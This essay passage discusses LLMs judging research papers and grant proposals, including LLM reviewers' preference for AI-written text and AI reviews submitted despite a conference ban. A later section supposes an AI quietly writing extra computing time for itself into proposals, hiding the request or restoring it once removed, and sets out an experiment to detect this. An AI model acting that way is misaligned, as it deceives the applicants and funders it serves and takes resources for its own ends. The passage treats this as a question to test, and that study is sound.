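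A similar gap appears in judgements of whole papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers accepted 78% of LLM-written papers and 49% of those by people. Rules against AI reviewing may not prevent this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of the reviews for a leading AI conference were almost entirely AI-generated, although the conference forbade it. In a sample of 18,000 of the conference's reviews, AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human reviews, and weighed different strengths and weaknesses from the human ones.

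The La Caixa Foundation's human checks should limit the harm to applicants who write their own proposals. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the foundation rejects a proposal early only if its LLM and two experts all find it weak, so a good human-written proposal could survive a low score from the LLM. If a funder let the LLM reject proposals by itself, applicants would not have this protection, and scientists would soon learn that writing their own proposals put them at a disadvantage.

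Laurito and colleagues compare this disadvantage to a tax, because people have to pay for an LLM to compete fairly. The subscription is cheap for an American university, so losing the choice of whether to use an LLM may matter more to most applicants. A scientist who would rather draft her own proposal, because writing it helps her decide what she wants, may still have to give it to an LLM before submitting it.

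### Whose ends a request serves

Everything so far is compatible with an AI that has no aims beyond finishing the document. A suspicious budget wouldn't be enough to prove that an AI was instead acquiring resources for itself. *Tools want to become agents* explains that a good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, including the AI itself. An AI that only gives advice could therefore recommend more work for AI simply because that is the best way to reach the owner's goal. So a proposal that asks for a lot of computing time could be either self-serving or good science.

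To test whether an LLM is working for the applicant, a researcher could give it the same project many times and vary only whether the computing time would run that LLM or an unrelated program of equal scientific value. An LLM working for the applicant should ask for about the same amount in both cases. Consistently larger requests when the LLM could use the time itself would be evidence of a different aim. The evidence would be stronger if the LLM hid the request under another heading, or put it back after the scientist had removed it.

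No published study of AI-written grant proposals, drug and reactor applications, pitches or prospectuses has shown an LLM trying to steer money towards itself. That is only mildly reassuring, because the studies measured vocabulary, errors, speed and success, and none tested for this behaviour. Żatuchin's result is a little more direct. An LLM trying to steer money towards itself might be expected to favour its own writing over that of rival LLMs, and the five that Laurito and colleagues tested showed no detectable sign of doing so. Their shared preference for AI-written text could still move a good deal of money away from people who write their own documents and towards those who use AI.
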